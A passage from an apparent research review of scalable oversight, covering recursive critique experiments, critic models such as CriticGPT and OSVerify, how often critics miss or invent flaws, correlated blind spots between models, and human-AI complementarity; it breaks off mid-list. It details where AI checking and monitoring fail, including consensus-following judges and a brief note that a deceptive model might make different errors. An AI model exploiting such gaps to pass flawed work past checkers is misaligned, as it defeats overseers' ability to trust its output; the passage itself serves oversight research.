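But the same net gain of six could come from eight questions that improved and two that got worse. If improving and getting worse were equally likely, a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in 18. The published totals don't distinguish between these cases, so the claim that critique keeps getting easier depends on a few questions whose details are unknown.

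### When models write the critiques

The more relevant test for scalable oversight is whether people can judge model-written critiques on questions they find hard themselves. Wen and colleagues used harder mathematics questions and reading questions from an exam for students majoring in English. Two versions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, wrote the answers and all the critiques that came before the final reader's judgment.

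In the table, "alone" means answering without help. The other columns give the accuracy of people, and then of the model, at each level.

| Setting | People: alone, critique, C², C³ | Model: alone, critique, C² |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8, 53.1, 56.3, 54.7 | 46.1, 47.7, 50.8 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8, 68.8, 70.3, 65.6 | 63.3, 61.7, 64.1 |
| English, 7B | 34.4, 59.4, 67.2, 64.1 | 52.3, 61.7, 64.8 |
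| English, 72B | 34.4, 67.2, 64.1, 71.9 | 65.6, 65.6, 68.0 |

People did much better after reading two of the model's answers than they did alone, but they could have simply copied a better answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue for testing whether oversight methods outperform simple deference to the model. People passed this test at the first level, beating the model's own answers in all four settings by between 1.6 and 7.0 points. They also beat the model's critiques of its own answers in three settings. So people were adding some judgement of their own, but not much.

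The results at higher levels are less encouraging. From C² to C³, accuracy fell in three settings and rose in one. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions per setting, so the falls would be one, three and two questions and the rise would be five. Across the four settings, that gives 159 correct answers out of 256 for critiques, 165 for C² and 164 for C³. Any one of these changes could be due to chance, but together they give no sign that a third level helps.

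This differs from the results when people wrote every level. It may be because two critiques by the same model often make the same points and the same mistakes, so the next reader learns less from the second. Wen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

People may also have relied more on the critiques as they accumulated. On the smaller model's mathematics, they spent 23.9 minutes per question at C² and 16.6 at C³. Their accuracy fell slightly, and their confidence barely changed, from 3.16 to 3.11.

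Wen and colleagues left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, which limits what these results can show. Without the questions it always got right, deferring to the model looks worse than it would in ordinary use. Leaving out the ones it always got wrong excludes the situation where people most need oversight to work, when a model makes the same mistake every time and nothing it writes hints at the right answer.

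### Models judging their own critiques

Wen and colleagues also tested the process using only models, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and reading. Most models struggled to improve on their original answers at any level of critique.

The researchers looked more closely at Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, using questions that a model had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts but less than 70% of the time. First-order critiques were more accurate than the answers in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Selecting questions this way probably explains some of that gain, because a model that was unlucky on its first ten attempts at a question will tend to do better later. C² was less accurate than first-order critique in seven of the ten combinations, and C³ was more accurate than first-order critique in only five.

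The results make more sense when split by what the critic had to work with. The table shows how often each model answered correctly at each level.

| Earlier pair | Gemma: critique, C², C³ | Qwen: critique, C², C³ |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3%, 89.8%, 92.8% | 98.4%, 97.1%, 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3%, 46.5%, 51.1% | 55.5%, 55.7%, 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 13.6%, 4.8%, 2.7% | 1.1%, 1.6%, 1.3% |

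When one of the pair was right, Qwen did slightly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin between them, and Gemma mostly did worse. When both were wrong, Qwen almost never recovered. Gemma recovered less often at each successive level but got better at keeping answers that were already right, which would be expected if it increasingly went along with whatever it read.

The failures are partly due to hard questions, which produce most of the pairs in which both answers are wrong. The prompts may also have contributed. In Wen and colleagues' worked examples, the question is which element has atomic number 6. By the third level, both reviewers and both judges agree on carbon, and the sample answer endorses it "based on this consensus". An example in which the reviewers were wrong would have shown the models that they could disagree.

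Wen and colleagues give no such breakdown for people, but judging from the mathematics scores, some people probably found the right answer after both original answerers had missed it. If people answer correctly 66.3% of the time, at least one of two independent answers will be right on at most about 89% of questions (1 − 0.337² ≈ 0.886), and on fewer if the mistakes cluster on hard questions. Yet C² readers scored 91% and C³ readers 94%. These scores exceed that limit by only one to three questions, and none of the other tasks shows such an excess.

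### Does the reader's task get smaller?

If people in the mathematics test did correctly answer questions that both answerers got wrong, either a critic or a later reader must have worked out the answer afresh. That is useful, but it is a different skill from judging a critique, and Wen and colleagues scored only the final answer.

A C³ reader could ignore most of the six earlier texts and look only at the point in dispute, which would make the task smaller. But the extra texts could also raise accuracy by giving more hints, even if critiques were no easier to judge than answers.

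The equal-effort votes don't settle this, because the voters at a given level never see each other's reasoning. A better comparison would give one reader two answers and two critiques, and another reader four independent answers. If both did equally well, that would show that people benefit from extra explanations, whether or not they are critiques.

The evidence is better for one mechanism that Wen and colleagues suggested, which is that comparing two things is easier than judging one. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and planted one methodological flaw in a copy of each. The typical design was about 1,050 words long, and the edit changed 2% of them. They asked models which of the two designs was sounder, and also had models score each design on its own. Every model was 4 to 19 points less accurate when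 it scored the designs separately. Opus 5, the best at scoring them separately, gave the sound design the higher score 68.8% of the time.

That still doesn't explain a further gain from C². The advantage may also shrink outside experiments, because someone checking a real research proposal rarely has an almost identical proposal without the flaw to compare it with.

### Noticing a flaw and giving it enough weight

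Ebadian and colleagues also tested what kind of help makes a flaw easier to judge, using 896 pairs on which at least one of three strong models had failed. Two of those models, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told what type it was. Separate reviews of the two designs also helped, even without any hint that someone had planted a flaw. A critique can therefore make the decision easier by narrowing the search, even for models much stronger than those in Wen and colleagues' tests.

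But the models could often identify the flaw even when they could not reliably judge how much it mattered. In one case, a flawed design left certain failures out of a win rate. A model called this "a red flag" when it read the sound design first, but praised the same choice when it read the flawed design first. Ebadian and colleagues checked cases in which a model chose correctly in only one order. For the more capable models, the explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw more than 86% of the time.

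People with graduate training in machine learning sometimes had trouble with the same decision. They reviewed pairs of designs, then learned what each planted flaw was meant to be, and judged 166 of 210 flaws to be real and consequential. In most of the other cases, they agreed that the method had changed but not that the change clearly made the experiment worse. The sample deliberately included many pairs that strong models had got wrong, so the share of doubtful flaws was probably higher than usual. Still, people may find it hard to judge how serious a specific criticism is even after they have been given it, and a further critique may just add another opinion.

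### Newer tests of the first step

No published study appears to have replicated Wen and colleagues' chain of human critiques or repeated it with recent models. Newer work mostly tests a single step, in which a person or model judges one critique.

Marro and colleagues provide the clearest sign that weak models can judge critiques in mathematics. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, answered 15.7% of their questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques matched those of GPT-5.4, which they used as a stand-in for the truth, 95.3% of the time. Across all eight models, agreement on critiques ranged from 88% to 96%, while the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%. The ranking of the models also hardly changed when weak models replaced the human adjudicators.

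Agreement can look high if most critiques deserve the same verdict, because a judge who always gave that verdict would do well. A good test therefore needs a good mix of sound and unsound critiques. Some of the disputes were also easy. In one, an answer confused the Hilbert-Schmidt norm with the trace norm, which are two ways of measuring the size of an operator. The critic pointed this out and the answerer admitted it. GPT-3.5 wrote that the critique was valid, but its recorded vote went to the answerer.

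People can judge critiques fairly consistently too. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) had three experienced data scientists judge models' critiques of AI agents doing customer service and data analysis. For each step a critic flagged, they decided whether the critique was right, had found the right place but explained the problem badly, or should not have flagged anything. On 15 runs that all three judged, their agreement was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This compares well with Ought's early experiments, in which people often disagreed about single steps of an argument.

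Judging the critiques took 20 to 30 minutes per run. Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours for annotating runs on a popular programming benchmark from scratch. The tasks are different, so the comparison only roughly indicates the time saved. The annotators also had an advantage over the critics, because they could see how the run turned out, while the critics saw only what had happened up to the step in question.

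The best critic tested located the flaw about 88% of the time but gave a sound explanation only about 65% of the time. Roughly a quarter of its critiques pointed to a real flaw but explained it badly. A checker who asked only whether something was wrong would accept these critiques. In a recursive scheme, a second critic might correctly attack the explanation and lead the next reader to dismiss a real flaw.

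Other papers offer brief support for the first step. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports results suggesting that judging one proposed error is easier than judging a whole solution. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* cites work in which models that could not find a reasoning error could often correct it once told where it was. But the advantage depends on having something specific to check. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct ratings.

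### Whether stronger models would change the result

The models Wen and colleagues tested date from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) finds that newer models are typically better than older ones at rating critiques of philosophical arguments. When one of two critiques was right, Gemma and Qwen did little better than chance at picking it, and a better judge would pick it more often.

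Training helps too, at least at the first level. In *Critique-RL* (2025), even a critic trained only on examples raised the accuracy of two small models on competition mathematics by 7.3 and 6.1 points, and reinforcement learning usually did better. *DeepCritic* (2025) comes closer to recursion. It found that a model's first critiques often just repeated the original calculation and so missed the error. The researchers had the model either recheck the step in a different way or criticise its own first critique, then trained another model on the results. The trained model's judgement improved, but because the training data mixed the two methods, the gain could have come from rechecking the step rather than from criticising the critique.

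More critiques from the same model don't always help. In *Critique-Coder* (2025), a model critiqued each of its finished programs 64 times, and picking the program with the most approvals brought no improvement. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that layers of model judges have limited value because the models share biases. Better models could make fewer mistakes at every level and still gain nothing from the third level if they share the mistakes that remain.

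### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would score people on whether they judged the critiques correctly. Experts would first establish which answers were flawed and which critiques and second-order critiques were sound. At each level, half of the items would be good and half bad, so guessing would score 50%. Separate groups of people with similar ability would each judge one level. Nobody would see the same question twice, and all groups would work at the same time, so that practice could not favour the higher levels.

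Current models would write the critiques, and the questions would include some to which every model gave the same wrong answer. The researchers would report results on those questions separately, since an average could hide a complete failure on them.

To test whether the task shrinks, an experiment would give some second-order readers all the earlier material and others only the disputed critique and the passage it refers to. If the second group was just as accurate and much faster, the critique would have reduced the problem to a smaller one. If the second group's accuracy fell sharply, the first group must have been relying on the rest of the material.

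The experiment would have to be much larger than Wen and colleagues'. Researchers would need about 1,400 independent judgements at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. At 15 minutes each, that is 350 hours of work per level, plus the experts' time. Marro and colleagues needed about 90 hours for all their human rulings, so this would be expensive but within reach of a large laboratory. If accuracy stopped rising after the second level, developers would do better to put the remaining effort into more first-level critics with different blind spots.

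## What happens to flaws no critic raises and to flaws critics invent

A checker can rule only on flaws that somebody raises. If no critic mentions the error in a proof, the proof passes, however good the checker is, so critics with different blind spots would help. The proof also passes if a critic finds the error but the checker wrongly dismisses the criticism.

Coverage is the share of flawed answers for which critics raise at least one real, serious flaw. Multiplying coverage by the checker's chance of accepting such a flaw gives the share of flawed answers that fail for a good reason. With 60% coverage and a checker who accepts 95% of real flaws, 57 of 100 flawed answers fail for a good reason. A perfect checker would raise this only to 60. With 90% coverage, a checker who accepts only 80% of real flaws would catch 72.

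The checker rejects a few more flawed proofs for the wrong reason, after believing a flaw that a critic invented. The same mistake also leads the checker to reject sound proofs, and the risk grows with each invented flaw, as it did with each extra premise in PremiseCheck. Critics who search harder therefore tend to catch more errors but also cause more good work to be rejected, unless the checking improves too.

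*AndroidFlux* (2026) measures the effect of checking on its own. A Gemini model looked for the first mistake in runs by AI agents operating mobile phones, then checked each mistake it reported. The check raised the share of flagged steps that were real mistakes from 87.2% to 90.8% and left the share of mistakes found essentially unchanged. Missing some mistakes was acceptable because the researchers wanted examples to build experiments on, but it would not be acceptable when deciding which work to approve.

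### Knowing that an answer is bad without saying why

A critic may fail to raise a flaw because it doesn't detect the flaw, or because it can recognize that the answer is bad but not identify why. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how much critics can detect but don't explain.

The researchers trained a single model both to rate answers and to criticise them, so it could use what it learned from one task in the other. The model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. The first was to take the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. The second was to have the model write a critique of each answer, have a person judge whether each critique was valid and how severe the problem was, and take the answer with the less serious problem. If choosing by rating yields better answers than choosing by critique, the model has information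 about flaws that its critiques leave out. The discrimination-critique gap is the difference in quality between the answers chosen by the two methods.

The gap was positive for summaries and for the puzzles with logical formulas. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for a reading comprehension exam, where using critiques to pick answers gave better results than using ratings. A negative gap is possible because a model can suggest a flaw it considers unlikely, and a check then shows whether the guess was right. A program checked the critiques for the artificial tasks.

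For summaries, the gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing ability. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their ratings improved too. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called the gap "surprisingly small" and said the team had since struggled to produce a clear example of it, even with a set of programs made for the purpose. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink as models grew.

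The measured gap may overstate the real one, because a model can rate summaries well for reasons unrelated to their flaws, such as recognising the style of a labeller who often makes mistakes. Choosing between only two answers can also make the gap look smaller. A perfect picker would beat a single random answer only 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a picker who chose at random, so even a large difference in knowledge can produce only a small difference in scores.

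*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides better material for testing whether critics can explain what is wrong. It contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and described the errors in the others. Models first had to classify a solution as correct or flawed and then identify any error. Another model compared each explanation with the expert's.

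The table gives the best score by any model tested. F1 combines the share of correct solutions that a model recognises with how often it is right when it calls a solution correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Identifying the error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.937 | 80.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.799 | 69.1% |
| Questions that apply theorems | 0.872 | 87.4% |
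| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.970 | 76.8% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but the wrong reasons | not applicable | 40.1% |

The two columns use different measures, so it is more informative to compare models within each column than to subtract one column from the other. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at identifying the error. A developer who tested only the verdicts would have considered the three models about equally useful as critics.

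The last row comes closest to a critique of a critique. Each argument correctly called a program right or wrong but gave a bad explanation, and the model had to say what was wrong with it. The best model managed this 40.1% of the time and human experts 26.4%. Experts may have disagreed partly because such a problem can be described in several reasonable ways. Still, a second critic seems to have much more trouble noticing that the reasons don't support a verdict when the verdict is correct.

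These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. Recchia and colleagues also had models or experts introduce some of the flaws on purpose, and a deceptive model might make different kinds of errors.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early attempt to catch more of the flaws in real work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) trained it from a GPT-4 model to criticise programs that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT is now of historical interest, but the researchers measured invented bugs as carefully as missed ones.

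To get programs with known bugs, the researchers paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT. Each contractor explained the bug as if reporting it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered program. This was much easier for someone who knew where the bug was, because raters without a known bug may not notice what a critique has left out. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automatic tests. The researchers suspected this was because raters agreed less about which critiques of those programs were good.

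CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They wrote fewer comments than the models, sometimes did not know a particular software library, and faced some very difficult bugs. On naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred the model's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

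CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that a longer list of complaints was more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. They controlled this trade-off by generating 28 possible critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest total:

predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticised

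Suppose one critique has a predicted quality of 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another has a predicted quality of 1.4 and criticises five. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the short critique scores higher, 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, 2.9 to 2.6. Raising the bonus therefore lets a developer get more thorough critiques without retraining the model, but it also produces more false alarms. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because they would have had to collect data and train a model separately for each one.

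OpenAI also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft. The resulting critiques were much more thorough than those contractors wrote alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they mainly checked the model's suggestions. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

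In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly low ratings. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the critiques helped contractors find problems, because the 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had reported one. Some contractors may also have believed a false criticism.

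The programs were short, and the researchers did not study bugs that spread across many lines. A critic can point to a faulty line more easily than to a problem in how ten files fit together. The researchers also assumed, without testing it, that catching more bugs would lead to a better model after training. Critics could introduce consistent mistakes into the labels, which might make training worse.

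### Searching widely and rejecting on one confirmed error

CriticGPT used one critique both to search for bugs and to persuade the reader that they were real. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* introduced OSVerify in October 2026 to separate these two jobs. OSVerify suits cases where models write many candidate solutions to a hard problem, few are valid, and an expert reads only those that pass. It is designed to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than a chosen share of valid ones.

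1. **Splitting.** A model divides the solution into two consecutive parts, then divides each part again. With the usual limit of two rounds, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole solution, its two halves and their four quarters. A piece that is too simple to divide stays whole.
2. **Error proposal.** A model looks for errors in each piece and explains how each could invalidate the solution. The system then merges identical proposals.
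3. **Error validation.** For each proposed error, a model decides whether it is unreal, minor or substantial. It repeats this judgement 16 times.
4. **Decision.** Each error's score is the share of votes calling it substantial. The solution's score is the highest score of any of its errors, and the system rejects the solution if this reaches a threshold.

Suppose critics propose three errors in a proof, and 2, 5 and 15 out of 16 votes rate them as substantial. With a threshold of 14 votes, the third error is enough to reject the proof. Averaging would give about seven votes and let the proof pass, even though two harmless oddities elsewhere don't make up for a fatal error.

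The error proposer always receives the problem and the complete solution, even when it checks only one piece, which reduces the risk of misreading a step out of context. When it checks the whole solution, it also looks for failures that no single line contains, such as a proof that finds a value but never shows that it is the smallest possible. This partly addresses the sceptics' worry about errors that lie between the parts, but only if the model detects those errors when it reads the whole solution.

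The researchers compared OSVerify with voting, in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times and the solution's score is the share of votes against it. The main tests used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025. They chose an older model to imitate work that is too hard for the model to solve reliably. Putnam100 contains 58 invalid and 50 valid solutions to competition problems, Hard2Verify contains 163 invalid and 37 valid solutions to difficult competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions to research problems.

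The table shows the percentage of invalid solutions that each method rejected. "Trained" means OSVerify after extra training for the validator.

| Benchmark | Valid solutions it may reject | Voting | OSVerify | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 85.8 |
| Putnam100 | 5% | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify | 0% | 60.9 | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| Hard2Verify | 5% | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
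| FirstProof-Eval | 0% | 29.5 | 50.4 | 57.8 |
| FirstProof-Eval | 5% | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

At the 5% limit, OSVerify sent people 46% fewer invalid solutions than voting did, on average across the three benchmarks. Training the validator raised the reduction to 57%.

More computing power alone does not explain the benefit. Increasing the votes on whole solutions from 16 to 64 did not improve results at the 5% limit. On Putnam100, with about 128,000 tokens per solution, voting rejected 41.4% of the invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 86.2%.

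The researchers attribute the advantage to the validator's narrower task, since it judges a single claimed error rather than a whole solution. On FirstProof-Eval, gpt-oss-120b separated invalid solutions from valid ones with an AUROC of 0.68, and substantial errors from minor or invented ones with an AUROC of 0.90. As in the PremiseCheck tests, AUROC is the chance of correctly telling which is which in a random pair with one item from each group.

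This is good evidence that judging a named error is easier, with two qualifications. People labelled the whole solutions, but a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were substantial, so the 0.90 partly measures agreement between two OpenAI models. The 0.90 also covers only errors that the proposer raised. Errors the proposer missed could not lower the score, which is why the system can reject only 58% of the invalid solutions even with a validator this good.

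### How many solutions an expert has to read

Let *p* be the share of candidate solutions that are valid, *R* the share of invalid ones that the system rejects, and *F* the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. The number of solutions an expert reads for each valid one that gets through is:

reviews per valid solution = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *R*) / (*p*(1 − *F*))

The 1 is the valid solution itself, and the fraction counts the invalid solutions that the expert reads along with it.

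If 5% of 1,000 candidate solutions to research problems like those in FirstProof-Eval are valid, a system that wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones passes 47.5 of the 50 on average. At that error rate, voting rejects 35.9% of the 950 invalid solutions and passes about 609, while OSVerify rejects 58.0% and passes 399.

| Method | Calculation | Reviews per valid solution |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 / 50 | 20 |
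| Voting | 1 + (0.95 × 0.641) / (0.05 × 0.95) | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 1 + (0.95 × 0.420) / (0.05 × 0.95) | 9.4 |
| OSVerify, trained | 1 + (0.95 × 0.377) / (0.05 × 0.95) | 8.5 |

If a review takes three hours, OSVerify saves the expert about 13 hours per valid solution compared with voting. The saving is smaller when valid solutions are more common. If half the candidates were valid, the expert would need about 1.7 reviews to find each valid solution with voting and 1.4 with OSVerify, and the extra computing might not be worth it.

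The formula leaves out the value of the valid solutions the system discards. In this example they number two or three out of 50, which would be a small loss if the solutions were interchangeable but a large loss if they included the only proof of an important theorem.

It also assumes that an expert will read everything that passes. If a developer used the same filter to label training data without expert review, 42% of the invalid proofs would receive a reward. A much stricter threshold would make sense for that purpose, even though it would reject more valid proofs, because a model can usually write more.

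### When a better validator no longer helps

One invented flaw can stop the filter from rejecting anything, which explains the zeros for Putnam100. With no false rejections allowed, the threshold has to be higher than the score of every valid solution. But gpt-oss-120b gave the maximum score to two of the 50 valid solutions, both official solutions to the competition, because all 16 votes rated a proposed error in each as substantial. Passing both meant rejecting nothing, so OSVerify stopped none of the 58 invalid solutions.

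The researchers fixed this by training the validator on 1,687 proposed errors, rewarding it for deciding correctly whether each one justified rejection. More than half came from valid solutions, so the validator got plenty of practice dismissing convincing but false criticism. After training, it could reject 85.8% of the invalid Putnam100 solutions without rejecting any valid ones. Much of the training material came from other Putnam problems, and the validator improved less on research problems.

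On Hard2Verify, training did not help. OSVerify already rejected about 85% of the invalid solutions, which the researchers say was the limit of the proposer's coverage. For roughly 25 of the 163 invalid solutions, the proposer apparently raised no flaw that a good validator could confirm.

The weak point was the search for errors, and a different way of searching did help. The researchers combined their validator with an existing method that rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks and looks for errors in each. At the 5% limit, this version rejected 94.4% of the invalid Hard2Verify solutions, compared with 84.7% for the version with OSVerify's own proposer.

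Splitting solutions further gave diminishing returns, with most of the rise in rejection rates coming by the second round. Many Putnam solutions were too short to divide again, but the benefit also levelled off for the longer research solutions. Smaller pieces help a model detect a bad line it had missed, but they wouldn't reveal where an obfuscated argument goes wrong if the model lacks the knowledge to check the individual steps.

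The published rejection rates are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions they used to measure performance. In a more realistic test on Putnam100, they set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions, with a target of 5% false rejections. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected nothing, because even a unanimous vote was not reliable enough to meet the target. The other benchmarks have no such test, and FirstProof-Eval has only 35 valid solutions, so the 5% limit there allows at most one false rejection.

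With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other reviewers missed. One was in an early version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. People had read the paper, and two leading AI systems had reviewed it in 12 rounds. So repeated review can leave a flaw in place, but we can't tell from OSVerify's successes how many flaws it missed itself.

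### Flaws that never reach a reviewer

Measuring what share of flaws critics catch is difficult because somebody has to find the ones they missed. Many studies avoid this work by asking people to judge only what the critics reported.

In *Counsel*, Pisupati and colleagues had annotators review an agent's run only if at least one model had flagged an error in it. Of 1,131 critiques, the annotators judged 555 correct, 289 right about the place but badly explained, and 287 unfounded. These counts measure precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, but not recall, the share of real flaws that the critics reported. The researchers say they chose this design because looking for unreported errors would have meant doing the original evaluation from scratch.

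Precision alone can make a less useful critic look better. Adding up the results for two of the models gives:

| Critic | Critiques | Fully correct | Share fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 148 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 250 | 58% |

Qwen3 has slightly higher precision, but GPT-OSS gave over 100 more correct critiques of the same agents' work. On the data analysis tasks, GPT-OSS gave 33 correct critiques and Qwen3 gave 19. We can't tell from these counts how many errors either critic missed. If the runs contained 40 real errors, GPT-OSS correctly explained about 83% of them and Qwen3 about 48%, but if they contained 400, those shares fall to about 8% and 5%.

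Planting errors in a paper lets researchers measure a critic's recall, at least for those errors, but makes it hard to identify flaws the critic invents. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used models to insert errors into research papers, then counted how many an AI reviewer found. In a manual check, 82.5% of the planted errors were valid. But when a reviewer complained about an unaltered passage, the researchers could not tell whether it had invented a flaw or found one that was already there. They also warn that models may plant errors that other models easily notice, which would make coverage look better than it is.

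Samples of natural errors are also biased. McAleese and colleagues used a set of bugs that had arisen naturally in code written by ChatGPT, but only ones that an earlier contractor had caught. These were easier for people to spot than the inserted bugs, and the set could not include any bug that every contractor had missed.

Even careful expert annotators miss some flaws. Annotators with PhD-level knowledge of mathematics judged every step of the solutions in Hard2Verify and found 42 solutions valid. The OSVerify researchers re-examined those 42 and judged five to be flawed, and an outside expert agreed.

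One of the five was about dividing a rectangle into smaller rectangles so that no three share a corner. The solution included the false claim that every cut must run all the way across. Its reason was that a cut that stopped inside would create a point where three rectangles have a corner. But if a wide rectangle rests on two squares, the cut between the squares stops at the wide rectangle's lower edge, where only the squares have corners. The rest of the proof depended on this claim. Before the correction, a critic that found the error would have received a penalty for inventing a flaw.

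A useful evaluation of critics would therefore combine three kinds of evidence. Planted errors give an estimate of the share of flaws that critics catch, rulings on the critics' other complaints show how many they invent, and a full expert review of a random sample of unflagged work shows what everyone missed. The expert review is expensive, but without it evaluators can't distinguish a critic that fails to report difficult errors from one that had none to find.

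### Adding a different critic

If two critics each find 40% of the flaws, together they can find from 40% to 80%. They find 40% if they notice the same flaws and 80% if they never notice the same one. If they find flaws independently, they find 64%. The second critic's contribution therefore depends on how many flaws it finds and on how much the flaws it misses differ from those the first critic misses.

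Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model together found 56.7%, about 21 more of the 150 errors.

Some or all of the gain could have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different model, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a different model but a cheaper and weaker one, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session.

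The overlaps suggest that the models tended to miss partly different errors. Among errors found by at least one of two reviews, both reviews found 52.2% when the same model wrote both reviews, but only 37% to 46% when different models did. The evidence is not very strong. Song could not verify that all the records of Claude's reviews were unedited model output, and excluded one run because a script already contained most of its findings word for word. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

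Models from different companies may also be growing more alike in their mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. It also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. A second company's model could therefore become less useful as a critic even as it gets better at the task.

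A critic may also be too lenient with work by a related model. In *Counsel*, Pisupati and colleagues found that critics did not flag significantly fewer steps when the agent came from their own model family. But critics could flag equally many steps and still miss different errors, so this result does not show whether using a critic from another family would catch more errors.

A second model can sometimes detect a problem without writing a critique. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, gave one model's answer to another and measured how surprising the second model found it. For an answer of *T* tokens, the measure is:

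surprise = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ is the probability that the second model assigns to each token, given the question and the tokens before it. For a one-token answer, the surprise is 1/*p*. In their example, the first model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. If the second model assigns "1942" a probability of 1%, the surprise is 100. For an answer with a probability of 90%, it would be about 1.1.

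On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting wrong answers. The first model's own uncertainty scored only 0.59, because a model that is confidently wrong shows little uncertainty. The second model did not have to be more capable, since the method's performance on this test was almost unrelated to how far the second model outperformed the first. This suggests that it mattered more that the two models had learned different things.

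Gorbett and Jana tested only small models, with at most eight billion parameters, and the signal was weaker on arithmetic problems with several steps. The signal also doesn't identify a flaw, so it gives a checker nothing to confirm or reject. But it could help a developer decide where to search. If a proof surprises a second model and no critic has found a flaw in it, the developer could send it to more critics or to an expert before accepting it.

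## Do people given smaller questions still catch the model's errors?

People can also serve as critics whose blind spots differ from the model's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and groups of three people on the same questions. The two models' results had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 means they always failed on the same questions. The correlation between people and a model was 0.41. People were slightly less accurate than Sonnet overall (62.5% versus 65.3%), but on 12.7% of all the questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong.

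A human checker is most useful on questions like those. Recursive critique could make people less useful there, because the small question each person receives comes with material that a model wrote. If people accept the model's mistakes along with its help, their verdicts no longer check its work. The Saunders experiment showed that a model's suggestions help people find more flaws, but we need a different measurement to learn what people do when the model is wrong.

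### How subtask delegation works

Subtask delegation splits a question into smaller ones, gives people those the model is unsure of, and combines the answers. In Ought's early experiments people did the splitting, but here a model does it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in five steps:

1. The model splits the question into subtasks, about nine on average.
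2. It answers each subtask and gives its confidence from 0 to 1.
3. The system flags every subtask with a confidence below 0.8.
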